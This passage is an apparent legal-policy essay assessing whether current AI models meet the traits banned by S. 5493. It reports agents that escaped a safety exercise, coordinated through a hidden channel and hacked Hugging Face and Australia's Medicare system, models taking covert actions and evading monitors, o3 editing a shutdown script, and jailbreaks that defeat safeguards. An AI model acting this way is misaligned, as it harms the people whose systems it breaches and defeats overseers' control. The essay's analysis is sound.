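If that is roughly right, today's models greatly accelerate the work of AI research in any ordinary sense. But the estimate rests on METR's uncertain doubling and several further assumptions, and squaring a number magnifies any error in it. If the rate of discovery rose by a factor of 1.3 instead, the same formula would give a labour speed-up of only about 1.7.

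The staff's own figure is weak support. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment from early 2025 in which AI tools made experienced programmers about 20% slower, though the programmers believed the tools were making them faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed. When METR tried to repeat the experiment, many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who refused were probably the ones AI helped most, so the new data would have understated its benefits.

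Another way to define "greatly" is to borrow the industry's standard. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". By Cotra's account, the company meets it when overall progress is, or soon will be, twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and when automation of AI R&D is a plausible cause. In court, an Anthropic executive would probably struggle to explain how progress could be dramatically accelerated without being greatly accelerated.

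In August, before METR published anything, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

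METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also from 5 November, agreed that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra interprets METR's report to mean that Anthropic has already met it.

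Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Some weeks before METR's report, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. METR's estimate was 1.9 times.

METR's figure depends partly on models that the public cannot use. Mowshowitz points out that if the graph showed only released models, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The steeper trend is clear only when unreleased models are included. The evidence of great acceleration is therefore stronger for the systems inside Anthropic than for the ones its customers use. S. 5493 covers internal deployment, so keeping a model unreleased would not exempt a lab.

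How much an AI can accelerate research also depends on hardware. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster whom Mowshowitz quotes, estimates that AI companies run their models with roughly 10,000 times as much compute as an ordinary user has. A lab can run thousands of copies of a model and give them the chips they need for experiments. Someone with the same model on one rented server could greatly accelerate only their own projects. Both own something with the banned capacity if the "system" in the bill is the model alone, but only the lab does if it includes the machines and software around the model.

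In Jones's model (*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, 2025), AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. Suppose that programming takes 40% of the time on a research project and AI makes it ten times faster. The project then takes 64% as long as before, a speed-up of about 1.6, even though AI writes nearly all the code. A threefold speed-up would require AI to take over much of the other 60%, including judgement, where models did worst in METR's November tests. A regulator could make the decision less arbitrary by measuring these shares at a lab and setting a number for "greatly". S. 5493, as far as Reason and the press have described it, leaves the meaning of "greatly" to the courts.

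## Does today's AI show the other banned traits, or already count as superintelligence?

Any one of the six traits makes a system illegal, so if a lab persuaded a court that its models do not greatly accelerate AI research, the models could still be illegal for having one of the other five.

### What counts as a capacity

Roll Call describes the weapons, deception and self-modification traits as capacities, the same word the bill uses for AI research. A capacity is something a system can do when someone tries to make it, whereas a tendency is something it does in ordinary use without being pushed. Much of the research on AI misbehaviour measures tendencies, such as how often a model lies when a lie would help it finish a task. A low rate is good for customers, but a model that lies once in a thousand attempts is still able to lie, so the low rate would not exempt it from a ban on capacity.

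Safeguards raise a similar problem. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and often add separate programs that screen users' messages and the model's replies. To find out what a model can do, evaluators usually test a version without some of these safeguards, because a refusal would hide the model's abilities. A model can therefore do well on a weapons test in the laboratory even if the version customers use does badly on it.

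A company might argue that its "system" is the whole product, including the filters, and that this system lacks the capacity. The argument has some force for a business that only resells access, but less for the developer, which also has the bare model on its own servers. It is very weak for a model that anyone can download. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish showed in 2023 that they could remove most of the refusals from Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 in computing costs.

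Even the filters on hosted models can be bypassed. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, wrote in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had found a "universal jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that reliably defeats the safeguards, for every system it had examined. But safeguards had improved. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. A law that looks only at capacity doesn't take such improvements into account.

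### Breaking into computers

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, announced on 16 July 2026 that an unknown attacker had hacked it. According to Narativ, a newsletter by the journalist Zev Shalev, OpenAI took at least a week to work out that the attacker was its own product.

During the safety exercise, the agents had found a way onto the internet and coordinated through a hidden message channel inside one of OpenAI's software tools. One message read, "We should obey collective". Sanders's office counts tens of thousands of messages, while Narativ counts hundreds of thousands. The sponsors say the breach took nearly two weeks to discover, and Shalev says "at least a week". These figures are compatible if the sponsors count from the break-in and Shalev counts from Hugging Face's announcement.

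In an August letter published by his office, Sen. Bernie Sanders told the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that the OpenAI hack was "a clear violation of federal law." He also quoted one of the targeted companies, which had described the hack as unprecedented. Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026) reported that OpenAI had slowed the release of Astra the week before.

The incident shows that the system OpenAI was testing had the capacity to break into a company, because its agents broke into one that was not expecting them. It is weaker evidence of a tendency to do so, because a safety exercise can put agents in artificial situations with unusual goals, and labs often run such exercises with some safeguards off.

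A break-in a month earlier is better evidence of how AI agents tend to behave. On 18 June, OpenAI's agents, assigned to research public health spending online, gained unauthorized access to Australia's Medicare system. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed this in September and that Australian officials were investigating. OpenAI had told the government only on 10 September, in a message to a public mailbox that staff check once a day. An AI oversight group called the break-in the first case of an AI agent choosing by itself to hack into a government. If the investigation confirms that account, the agents broke in without being asked to.

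There is also direct evidence about publicly available models. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. Claude's safeguards were on throughout, but the attackers got past them by splitting the operation into harmless-looking pieces and telling the model that it was working for a security firm.

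In April 2026, the AI Security Institute published a more controlled test, a 32-step takeover of a simulated corporate network. The institute estimated that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations, completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, which anyone could use, completed 16 steps on average. The network had no staff defending it, so these results exaggerate what the models could do against a well-run company. The best public models have improved since.

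Today's AI clearly shows this trait, whichever way a court reads it. Reason mentions hacking but focuses on automated research, although hacking is easier to prove.

Banning this trait would also do the most unintended harm. Companies pay security firms to attack their networks and report what they find, and those firms now rely heavily on AI. Finding a flaw takes the same skill whether the goal is to fix it or exploit it. Unless the full wording makes an exception for authorized testing, the ban would take these tools away from defenders in the United States while attackers abroad kept them.

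### Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons

The best evidence on weapons concerns biology. Roll Call lists the three kinds of weapon with "or", so helping with one kind should be enough to count as the banned trait.

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on its tests of the model, described a small controlled trial in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Experts gave the first group's plans an average score of 25% and the second group's 63%. Anthropic decided it could not rule out that Claude meaningfully increased the risk, and released the model with stricter protections than it had used before.

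Models also do well on tests of practical laboratory knowledge. In *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), Götting, Medeiros and colleagues collected 322 questions about problems that arise in virology experiments and are hard to look up. Expert virologists, who saw only questions in their own specialties, answered 22% correctly. OpenAI's o3 answered 44% correctly.

But knowing how to do laboratory work is different from getting a beginner to do it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes an eight-week trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks in a real laboratory, modelled on the work needed to make a virus from its genetic code. Half had AI models and the internet, and half had the internet alone. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without it. The AI group did somewhat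 better at several individual steps, such as growing cells, but the trial was too small to confirm a modest benefit, and it used models from summer 2025.

The two trials conflict less than they seem to, because the first measured written plans and the second measured hands-on work. According to Roll Call, the bill bans the capacity to uplift the "design" of weapons, which is closer to planning. The bill's wording therefore covers the kind of help for which the evidence is stronger, and the main reason for doubting that AI has made biological attacks much easier would not help a defendant much.

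Sanders relies on different evidence. The August letter says that AI had just been used "for the first time ever to create new viruses", which in the wrong hands could lead to weapons that kill tens of millions of people. This was arguably not the first time, because in September 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported using AI to write complete genomes for new viruses. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses, all of which infect bacteria and are harmless to people.

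The Stanford work used Evo, a model trained on DNA instead of ordinary text. Its developers had left viruses that infect humans and animals out of the training data. The work shows that AI can help design a virus, but not that a chatbot can help design a weapon. It also shows that a specialised biology model much smaller than any frontier system might have the trait, particularly if someone trained it further on the missing data. Medical researchers want such models for treating infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

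Frontier models without their safeguards probably have this trait. Whether they have it with safeguards is arguable and depends on how much help counts as uplift, and for whom. The evidence on nuclear weapons is much thinner, partly because governments keep the relevant tests secret. The hardest part of building a nuclear weapon is usually obtaining the uranium or plutonium, which no chatbot can supply, but a ban on help with "design" would apply regardless.

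### Deceiving people

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine should count as thinking if it could pass for a person in a written conversation. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran that test in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then picked which one was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, judges took it for the person 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real person. Llama 3.1 405B did about as well as the people, at 56%.

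Those models deceived people because the experimenters told them to. If "the capacity to deceive humans" has its ordinary meaning, deceiving people on instruction still counts, so every capable chatbot has the trait, as does any model that can write a convincing fraudulent email.

The sponsors presumably meant something narrower, a system that misleads the people responsible for it. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research tested models for this in more than 180 simulated situations where hiding something would help them reach a goal. They counted "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. OpenAI's o3 took covert actions in 13% of cases, and in 0.4% after training designed to reduce them.

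That is about a thirtyfold reduction in the tendency, but the capacity remained. The trained model understood its situation as well as before and still occasionally misled people. The researchers also warned that some of the improvement might have come from the models recognising that they were being tested, a problem that persists. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quoted at length in November 2026, reported more signs than before that the model knew when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

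The July agents hid their messages from OpenAI, which is the closest case to this kind of deception outside a laboratory. But hiding a conversation is different from telling somebody something false, so a narrow definition of the trait might exclude what the agents did.

Under a broad reading of deception, today's chatbots clearly have the trait, and the bill would ban nearly all of them. Under a narrow reading, at least some frontier models have it, though they mostly show it at low rates and in situations that researchers devised. To exempt ordinary chatbots by requiring a strong tendency to deceive, the sponsors would have to drop the word "capacity".

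### Modifying its own functions

A model's weights normally stay fixed until the developer trains a new version, and what looks like learning during a conversation disappears when the conversation ends. If "functions" means the weights, a chatbot cannot modify its own functions while people use it.

Researchers have built systems that can. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues at MIT gave a model short passages and had it write study notes, which a program then used to retrain it. The researchers rewarded it for notes that led to better answers. A model retrained on the passages alone answered 33.5% of questions about them correctly from memory, and one retrained on its own notes answered 47%. The starting model was one of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, with about 7.6 billion parameters, trained on 18 trillion tokens. By the formula given earlier, that training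 took about 8 × 10^23 operations, less than a tenth of the threshold for the pause. The precursor ban would still cover the system, unless prosecutors also had to show that this particular system could lead to superintelligence.

Other systems rewrite the software around the model without changing its weights. An AI agent is a model plus a program that gives it tools, instructions and a record of its work. Zhang, Hu and colleagues, in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), had an agent repeatedly edit that program's code and keep the versions that worked. Its score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 20% to 50% with the same underlying model.

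Commercial coding agents do a mild version of this when they write notes for themselves that change how they behave next time. They can also edit their own settings files if the user lets them. Whether any of this counts as modifying "functions" depends on how the term is defined and on whether the system is the model alone or the model with its software. Some research systems clearly have the trait, but it is arguable whether commercial products do.

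The monitoring that Stan found in the sponsors' section-by-section summary would suit coding agents better than an outright ban, because a ban would require someone to decide on the first day whether a notes file counts as a function.

### Resisting shutdown

The summary by Sanders and Casar suggests that the sixth trait is "subverting shutdown commands". If so, the best-known evidence comes from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how AI systems might escape control. In 2025 it gave models a series of simple math problems and warned them partway through that the computer they were using would shut down if they asked for the next problem. A model could prevent this by editing the shutdown program. OpenAI's o3 did so in 79 of 100 runs. It still edited the program in 7 of 100 runs when it was told to allow the shutdown.

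The result caused some alarm and much argument over what it meant. The models had been told to finish the problems and warned that they might be switched off, so they may have prioritized the wrong instruction. When Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the experiment with explicit instructions that shutdown took precedence, o3 stopped resisting. That is a strong reason to doubt that the model had anything like an urge to survive.

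It would be a weak defence under a ban on capacity. Disabling the shutdown program took one edit to one file, which any competent coding model can make if it has permission, so on that view every capable agent has the trait. It is much less clear that any model could stop a company from cutting the power to its own servers, and a court that thought "subverting" required this would probably find the trait absent. The agents in the July incident went undetected for a week or more, but nothing in the sponsors' account suggests that they resisted once OpenAI tried to stop them.

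### Is any current model already superintelligent?

Current models are much closer to meeting the September summary's standard, to "match or exceed" people across "a broad range" of tasks, than they are to meeting the later standard of beating people at most tasks.

The strongest evidence that AI has already surpassed people comes from mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 research problems. Mowshowitz reported that the model had been given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. In November, an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, which had been one of the most famous open questions in mathematics for well over a century. In this field, the average adult, or even the average mathematician, is no longer a useful benchmark for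 AI.

But mathematics is one domain, and an unusually favourable one, since a computer can often check whether a proof is right. The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 with 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, including architectural drawings, animations, product designs and computer games. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would find it at least as good. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%.

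The index gives credit for a tie, so it fits "match or exceed" almost perfectly. Fable 5.2 matches or exceeds a professional on about four projects in ten. Whether that is "a broad range" depends partly on which kinds of work those projects involve. It probably is if they cover most kinds on the list, but if nearly all are in writing, data and programming, a defendant could plausibly call the range narrow.

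Under the later wording, a system must beat people at most tasks, meaning more than half, and ties no longer count. Fable 5.2 would therefore score at most 41.3%, and probably less. METR also found that models remain weak where work calls for judgement. On this evidence, no public model meets the performance requirement today.

There are two complications. First, the index compares AI with professionals, while both versions of the definition refer only to "human" performance. Most adults could not produce an architectural drawing that a client would accept. Against an ordinary person, Fable 5.2 would win on far more than 41.3% of these projects, very possibly most. A prosecutor who persuaded a court to use that standard might argue that the permanent ban already applied. The word "most" would not protect the labs, although a definition that named professionals or experts would.

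The other complication is how quickly the score has risen, from 2.5% to 41.3% in about thirteen months. It cannot keep rising at that pace indefinitely, because it cannot pass 100%, but even a much slower pace would take it above 50% before a Congress elected in 2026 finished its term.

The objection that the September wording described AGI was correct. If the sponsors had kept that wording, the remark about Astra by OpenAI's president, which Walker reported, could have become evidence against the company. In the sponsors' favour, though, a lab can run thousands of copies of a model at once, day and night, and have them share what they learn. Even if each copy is only as good as a professional, together they can do things that no professional can, so the difference between AGI and superintelligence may be smaller than the definitions suggest.

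On the danger half of the definition, nobody has shown that a current model could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The July agents broke into one company and stayed hidden for a week or more, which is alarming but far from holding power against governments trying to take it back. According to Roll Call, Sanders told reporters of a fear that AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic. A system that could do nothing worse than that would not meet this half of the definition.

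Supporters of the bill inside the industry mostly talk about future AI. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking in a personal capacity, as saying that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity". This forecast is about later systems and could be true even if no current model counts as superintelligence.

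It would be hard to prove that a model met the danger part of the definition before it was too late, because no safe test could have a system carry out the plan. Evaluators can only test separate abilities, such as hacking, deception and weapons knowledge, and estimate how dangerous they would be together. The sponsors' list of precursor traits includes much the same abilities.

| Trait or definition | Main evidence | Verdict on current models |
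|---|---|---|
| Hacking into computers | The Hugging Face and Medicare breaches; Claude Code attacks on about thirty organisations; 16 of 32 steps for Claude Opus 4.6 in a simulated attack | Clearly present, including in public models |
| Helping to design weapons | Plans scored 63% with Claude Opus 4 and 25% without it; no overall benefit to novices in a laboratory | Probably present without safeguards; arguable with them |
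| Deceiving people | GPT-4.5 passed as human 73% of the time; covert actions by o3 fell from 13% to 0.4% after training | Clearly present if any deception counts; less common if the model must mislead its overseers |
| Modifying its own functions | Models that retrain on their own notes; agents that rewrite their own code | Present in research systems; arguable in products |
| Resisting shutdown, if it is the sixth trait | o3 blocked shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, but not when told that shutdown took precedence | Present if editing a file is enough; otherwise not shown |
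| Superintelligence, September summary | 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index; new mathematical proofs | Arguable |
| Superintelligence by performance, later text | The same results, with ties no longer counting | Absent against professionals; arguable against ordinary adults |
| Superintelligence by danger | No demonstration of anything close | Absent |

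## Who could be punished, and would the law give fair warning?

Today's frontier models can hack, so their developers could face the bill's penalties even if a court decided that the models did not automate research. Their risk would depend on what prosecutors must prove about a defendant's state of mind and on whether the bill's wording is too vague to enforce.

### Prison and the "corporate death penalty"

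Under the summary that Sanders and Casar released in early September, people could face up to 20 years in prison and companies could face "the corporate death penalty." The full text also includes the 20-year maximum, but Fortune reports that it applies "in some cases", so some violations presumably carry less. A first offender whose model had hurt nobody would probably get much less than 20 years. But even if judges rarely impose the maximum, a defendant who could get 20 years at trial has a strong reason to plead guilty in exchange for two.

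"Corporate death penalty" is a slogan with no fixed legal meaning. Stoll, in *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Superintelligence Ban With ‘Corporate Death Penalty’*, explained that it generally means forcing a company to dissolve or revoking its authority to operate. At the time, Sanders's office had not explained how the punishment would work or whether a company's assets would be liquidated. Ganglani (2026), in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, reports that the maximum penalty in the full text is judicial dissolution, in which a court orders the business to shut down. This report comes from a personal technology blog and deserves some caution, but it fits the slogan's usual meaning.

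Dissolution is much harsher than losing the federal charter that the bill would require for work on advanced AI. OpenAI might not survive either penalty, but Google's parent company, Alphabet, could lose a charter and still run its search engine. Dissolving Alphabet would end the search business too, unless the court could limit the order to a subsidiary that did the AI work.

A dissolved company normally sells its assets to pay its creditors. An AI lab's most valuable asset may be the weights of its best model, but if the bill bans possessing that model, nobody in the United States could legally buy them.

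Dissolution is also hard to reverse. In 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice over its shredding of documents about Enron, a client that had collapsed in an accounting scandal. The firm, which had employed about 85,000 people worldwide, soon gave up auditing public companies. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005 because the trial judge had not properly told the jury what state of mind the crime required. By then the firm had only about 200 employees.

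Ganglani contrasts the bill with the European Union's AI Act, which has a maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. That maximum is for forbidden practices, such as social scoring. Developers of general-purpose models face at most €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher. Alphabet had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, so a 3% fine would be about $10.5 billion, which would hurt the company but not close it.

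### Who could be charged

The executives who approve a training run or a release are the obvious defendants, and Ganglani thinks researchers could be liable too. An engineer who helps train a model is developing it in the ordinary sense of the word. It is less clear whether a contractor who labels training data is also developing it. The ban on funding covers investors, and the ban on possession covers anyone who keeps a downloaded copy of a forbidden model.

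In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court accepted the rule that a company is criminally liable for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. One engineer's crime could therefore put a lab at risk of dissolution, even if the directors did not know about it.

Few of these people would go to prison merely for a connection to a forbidden model, because prosecutors would also have to prove a guilty state of mind. According to Reason, proving recklessness would meet that requirement.

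### What the defendant has to know

American lawyers usually define states of mind using the Model Penal Code. The American Law Institute, a group of judges, lawyers and professors, published the code in 1962 as a template for criminal laws. Congress never adopted it, but federal courts often borrow its four categories: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence.

Suppose a lab tests a new model by having some engineers use it to run experiments while others work without it. Those with the model finish 1.6 times as fast, but the test is small, so the true figure could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.4. The executive in charge reads the result and releases the model. A year later, prosecutors have evidence that the model greatly accelerates AI research.

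She acted purposely if she wanted the model to have this trait, perhaps because she planned to sell the model to other labs as a research assistant. Under the code, hoping the trait was there is enough.

She acted knowingly if she was aware of a high probability that the model had the trait, unless she actually believed that it did not. One inconclusive test probably doesn't prove she was aware of that. But if she expected a second test to find the trait and cancelled it to avoid confirmation, a federal court could treat her as having known, under the rule the Supreme Court set out in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011).

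Recklessness requires that the executive consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk. She read the report, so she was aware of the risk, but whether it was justifiable depends partly on why she took it. The code's official commentary gives the example of a surgeon who performs an operation that is very likely to be fatal because the patient has no safer chance of survival. The executive might point to the model's value in medicine, or to an outside evaluator she asked to check the result.

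Her decision must also have been a "gross deviation" from what a law-abiding person would have done in her position. Other labs release models on uncertain evidence, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, and this would help her. But common practice is not a complete defence. If Congress had just outlawed the trait because it thought the whole industry was careless, a jury might agree.

An executive is negligent if she doesn't notice a risk that a reasonable executive would have noticed, for instance because she didn't read a report about it. Reason mentions only reckless and intentional violations, so negligence presumably would not be a crime.

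A jury might well acquit the executive if she had ordered a larger test and released the model to only a few customers while she waited for the results. It would be more likely to convict her if she had released the model the next morning to beat a competitor. Schlangen is right that people could go to prison without meaning to break the law, but guessing wrong is not in itself reckless.

Executives at a real frontier lab might have more trouble than she would. Anthropic warned investors about its own acceleration threshold, so its leaders could hardly claim they had never considered the risk.

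In discussing recklessness, Schlangen refers to "policymakers at federally chartered AI companies", presumably meaning the people who set company policy. These companies would already have the new department's permission to do business, so the objection applies even to people who are trying to comply. The recklessness standard would matter most before they knew what a model could do. Once tests had clearly shown a forbidden trait, keeping the model would be a knowing violation, so changing "recklessly" to "knowingly" in the bill would no longer help them.

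The recklessness standard also partly answers the worry that developers would avoid testing. An executive who doesn't test a model because they suspect it has a forbidden trait is already aware of a risk. Frontier labs know that models like theirs can hack, so they could rarely plead ignorance. A hobbyist who downloads a model without reading about its abilities might be unaware of the risk, and would then be innocent.

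The sponsors have a good reason to choose recklessness. Hardly anyone in the industry wants to lose control of an AI system. The danger the sponsors describe comes from people who see a risk and carry on because their competitors do. A law limited to knowing violations would also reward labs for keeping their tests inconclusive. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that recklessness was enough to convict someone of making threats, even though the First Amendment was at stake.

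The length of the sentence is harder to defend. Federal law sets a maximum of eight years for involuntary manslaughter, which covers killing someone through gross carelessness. If the 20-year maximum applies to reckless violations, a developer who recklessly released a forbidden model that hurt nobody could get more than twice as long. S. 321, Senator Hawley's bill in the same U.S. Congress, would ban importing AI from China or exporting it there. The bill borrows its penalties from export control law, which also has a 20-year maximum, but it punishes only people who act "willfully", which in federal criminal law usually means they knew their conduct was illegal.

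### The comparison with nuclear weapons

In their summary, Sanders and Casar defended the 20-year maximum as "similar to existing penalties related to unlawfully developing nuclear weapons". Penalties under the relevant federal statutes vary a good deal.

| Statute | Conduct | State of mind | Prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 832(a) | Taking part in or supporting a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons program | Willful participation or knowing support | Up to 20 years |
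| 18 U.S.C. 832(c) | Developing or possessing a radiological weapon without authority | Not stated | Any term of years, or life |
| 42 U.S.C. 2122 and 2272(b) | Developing, making or possessing an atomic weapon | Knowing | At least 25 years, up to life |
| 42 U.S.C. 2272(a) | Handling nuclear material or running a nuclear facility without the required licence | Willful | Up to 10 years, or life if meant to harm the United States or help a foreign nation |

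The comparison is correct for the first statute, and "related to" is loose enough to include it. But the statute that most directly covers unlawfully developing a nuclear weapon has a minimum sentence of 25 years, longer than the bill's maximum, so the sponsors' comparison makes the bill's prison terms sound harsher than they are.

Comparing S. 5493 with the ban on atomic weapons weakens the case for the bill, because the weapons ban is narrower. It requires knowledge, so someone who recklessly helped to develop an atomic weapon without knowing it would not be guilty under that section. It also covers fewer things. The Atomic Energy Act defines an atomic weapon as a device whose "principal purpose" is use as a weapon or in developing one, so a power station doesn't qualify, even though it uses the same physics. S. 5493 would ban an AI model based on what it could do, regardless of what its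 owner built it for.

The closest parallel in nuclear law to the precursor ban is the licensing of materials such as enriched uranium, which can be used in either a reactor or a bomb. Congress allows private companies to have these materials if they get a licence. The ordinary maximum sentence for willfully having them without one is ten years, half the maximum in S. 5493.

### Are "could lead to" and "greatly accelerate" too vague?

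A criminal law violates the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process if ordinary people cannot understand it, or if it lets police and prosecutors decide for themselves whom it covers. Courts call this the vagueness doctrine, and a law is not vague just because it is strict, sweeping or foolish.

The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in *Johnson v. United States* (2015). The Armed Career Criminal Act sets a minimum sentence of 15 years for illegally possessing a gun if the defendant has three earlier convictions for violent felonies or serious drug offences. One clause classed a felony as violent if it presented "a serious potential risk" of injury. Prosecutors used that clause against Samuel Johnson because of an earlier conviction for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun. Under the Court's precedents, judges had to ignore what a defendant had done and imagine the ordinary case of the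 crime. They then had to decide whether that imagined case was risky enough, without knowing how much risk the clause required. The Court held that the two uncertainties together made the clause too vague.

The Supreme Court used the same reasoning in *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018). The government wanted to deport James Dimaya, a lawful permanent resident with two burglary convictions, under a law covering felonies that by their nature involve a "substantial risk" of physical force. The justices held 5–4 that this law also required judges to imagine an ordinary case and measure it against an unclear standard.

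If prosecutors have to prove that a model "could lead to" superintelligence, the phrase has both of these problems. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the jury would have to imagine how the defendant's model could lead to one. It would then have to decide whether that was likely enough, and "could" sets no minimum probability.

The phrase's vagueness matters most if the six listed traits are only examples, because a developer could then go to prison for an ability that the bill never mentions. It matters less if the phrase is an extra condition, since prosecutors would first have to prove one of the listed traits. It would hardly matter if the phrase only explains why Congress chose the six, because juries would never have to apply it.

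"Greatly accelerate" would be easier to defend. In *Johnson*, the Court said it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what someone actually did. Under many criminal laws, juries already judge matters of degree, such as whether force was excessive, and a jury could judge how much a particular model helps a particular group of researchers.

The comparison between research with and without the model is the weak point, because the result can depend on whether researchers without the model have older AI tools or none. In *International Harvester v. Kentucky* (1914), the Supreme Court rejected a law that punished companies for colluding to move prices above or below "real value", meaning what goods would have fetched in a fair market under normal conditions. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that requiring people to guess such a price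 demanded "gifts that mankind does not possess". Estimating how fast a lab would be moving today if AI had never helped it requires a similar guess. A court could avoid the problem by asking only how much faster researchers work with the model than with the tools they had before.

The word "automate" is also less of a constitutional problem than it seems, because a court can choose among the possible meanings of an ambiguous word. If serious doubt remains after the judge has tried every other way of interpreting it, the rule of lenity favours the defendant. Here, that would mean reading "automate" to require that a system do all of the research.

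The owners of the most capable models would get the least help from the vagueness doctrine. The Court held in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) that someone whose conduct a law clearly covers generally cannot complain that it is unclear for other people. *Johnson* weakened that rule somewhat by confirming that a law can be vague even if it clearly covers some conduct. But a lab with a model that can take over a corporate network would still struggle to argue that it had no warning about the hacking trait. A court could also strike out "greatly accelerate" as vague and leave the rest of the list in force. The lab would do better to argue that the bill is too broad, but the Constitution gives Congress much more freedom to pass broad laws than vague ones.

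### What could make the bill clearer

Courts are more tolerant of vague wording when prosecutors must prove a guilty state of mind. Federal drug law treats chemicals "substantially similar" to certain controlled drugs like the drugs themselves. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), a man who had sold "bath salts", a stimulant, argued that this was vague. The Court said prosecutors had to prove he knew either that the substance was controlled or the features that made it substantially similar, and that this requirement reduced any vagueness. A recklessness requirement would do less to reduce vagueness in S. 5493, because recklessness requires less awareness than knowledge does.

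It would also help only with uncertainty about facts. Suppose the executive's test had been precise and shown a speed-up of exactly 1.4. Her lawyer advises her that 1.4 is not "great", and she releases the model. If a court later decides that 1.4 is great, she has little defence, because she knew every relevant fact and a mistake about the law is usually no excuse. Requiring knowledge instead of recklessness would not protect her, though requiring that she act "willfully" probably would. A numerical threshold in the bill would be better still, because she would know before the release whether it was legal.

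The Department of Artificial Intelligence could supply that number. It might decide, for instance, that a model greatly accelerates research if it doubles engineers' speed on a standard set of experiments. Congress already lets officials fill in the details of some crimes. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the attorney general temporarily add new drugs to the list of controlled substances, making it a crime to manufacture them.

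Written guidance could also protect companies that relied on it. In *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corporation* (1973), a company charged with dumping waste in a river said that the government's regulations had led it to believe this was legal. The Court held that the company should have had the chance to prove this claim at trial. A lab with a written ruling that its model lacked the banned traits could make the same argument. A general charter would be weaker evidence, because it would permit the company to operate but would not describe any particular model.

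These remedies all depend on a department that would not exist when the bill passed. If the precursor ban took effect immediately, developers would have to obey it for months or years without official guidance, while a hostile administration could decide which labs to prosecute. The sponsors could fix this by delaying the precursor ban until the department had defined each trait and published a test for it. The pause would still stop the largest training runs in the meantime.

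### People who already have a forbidden model

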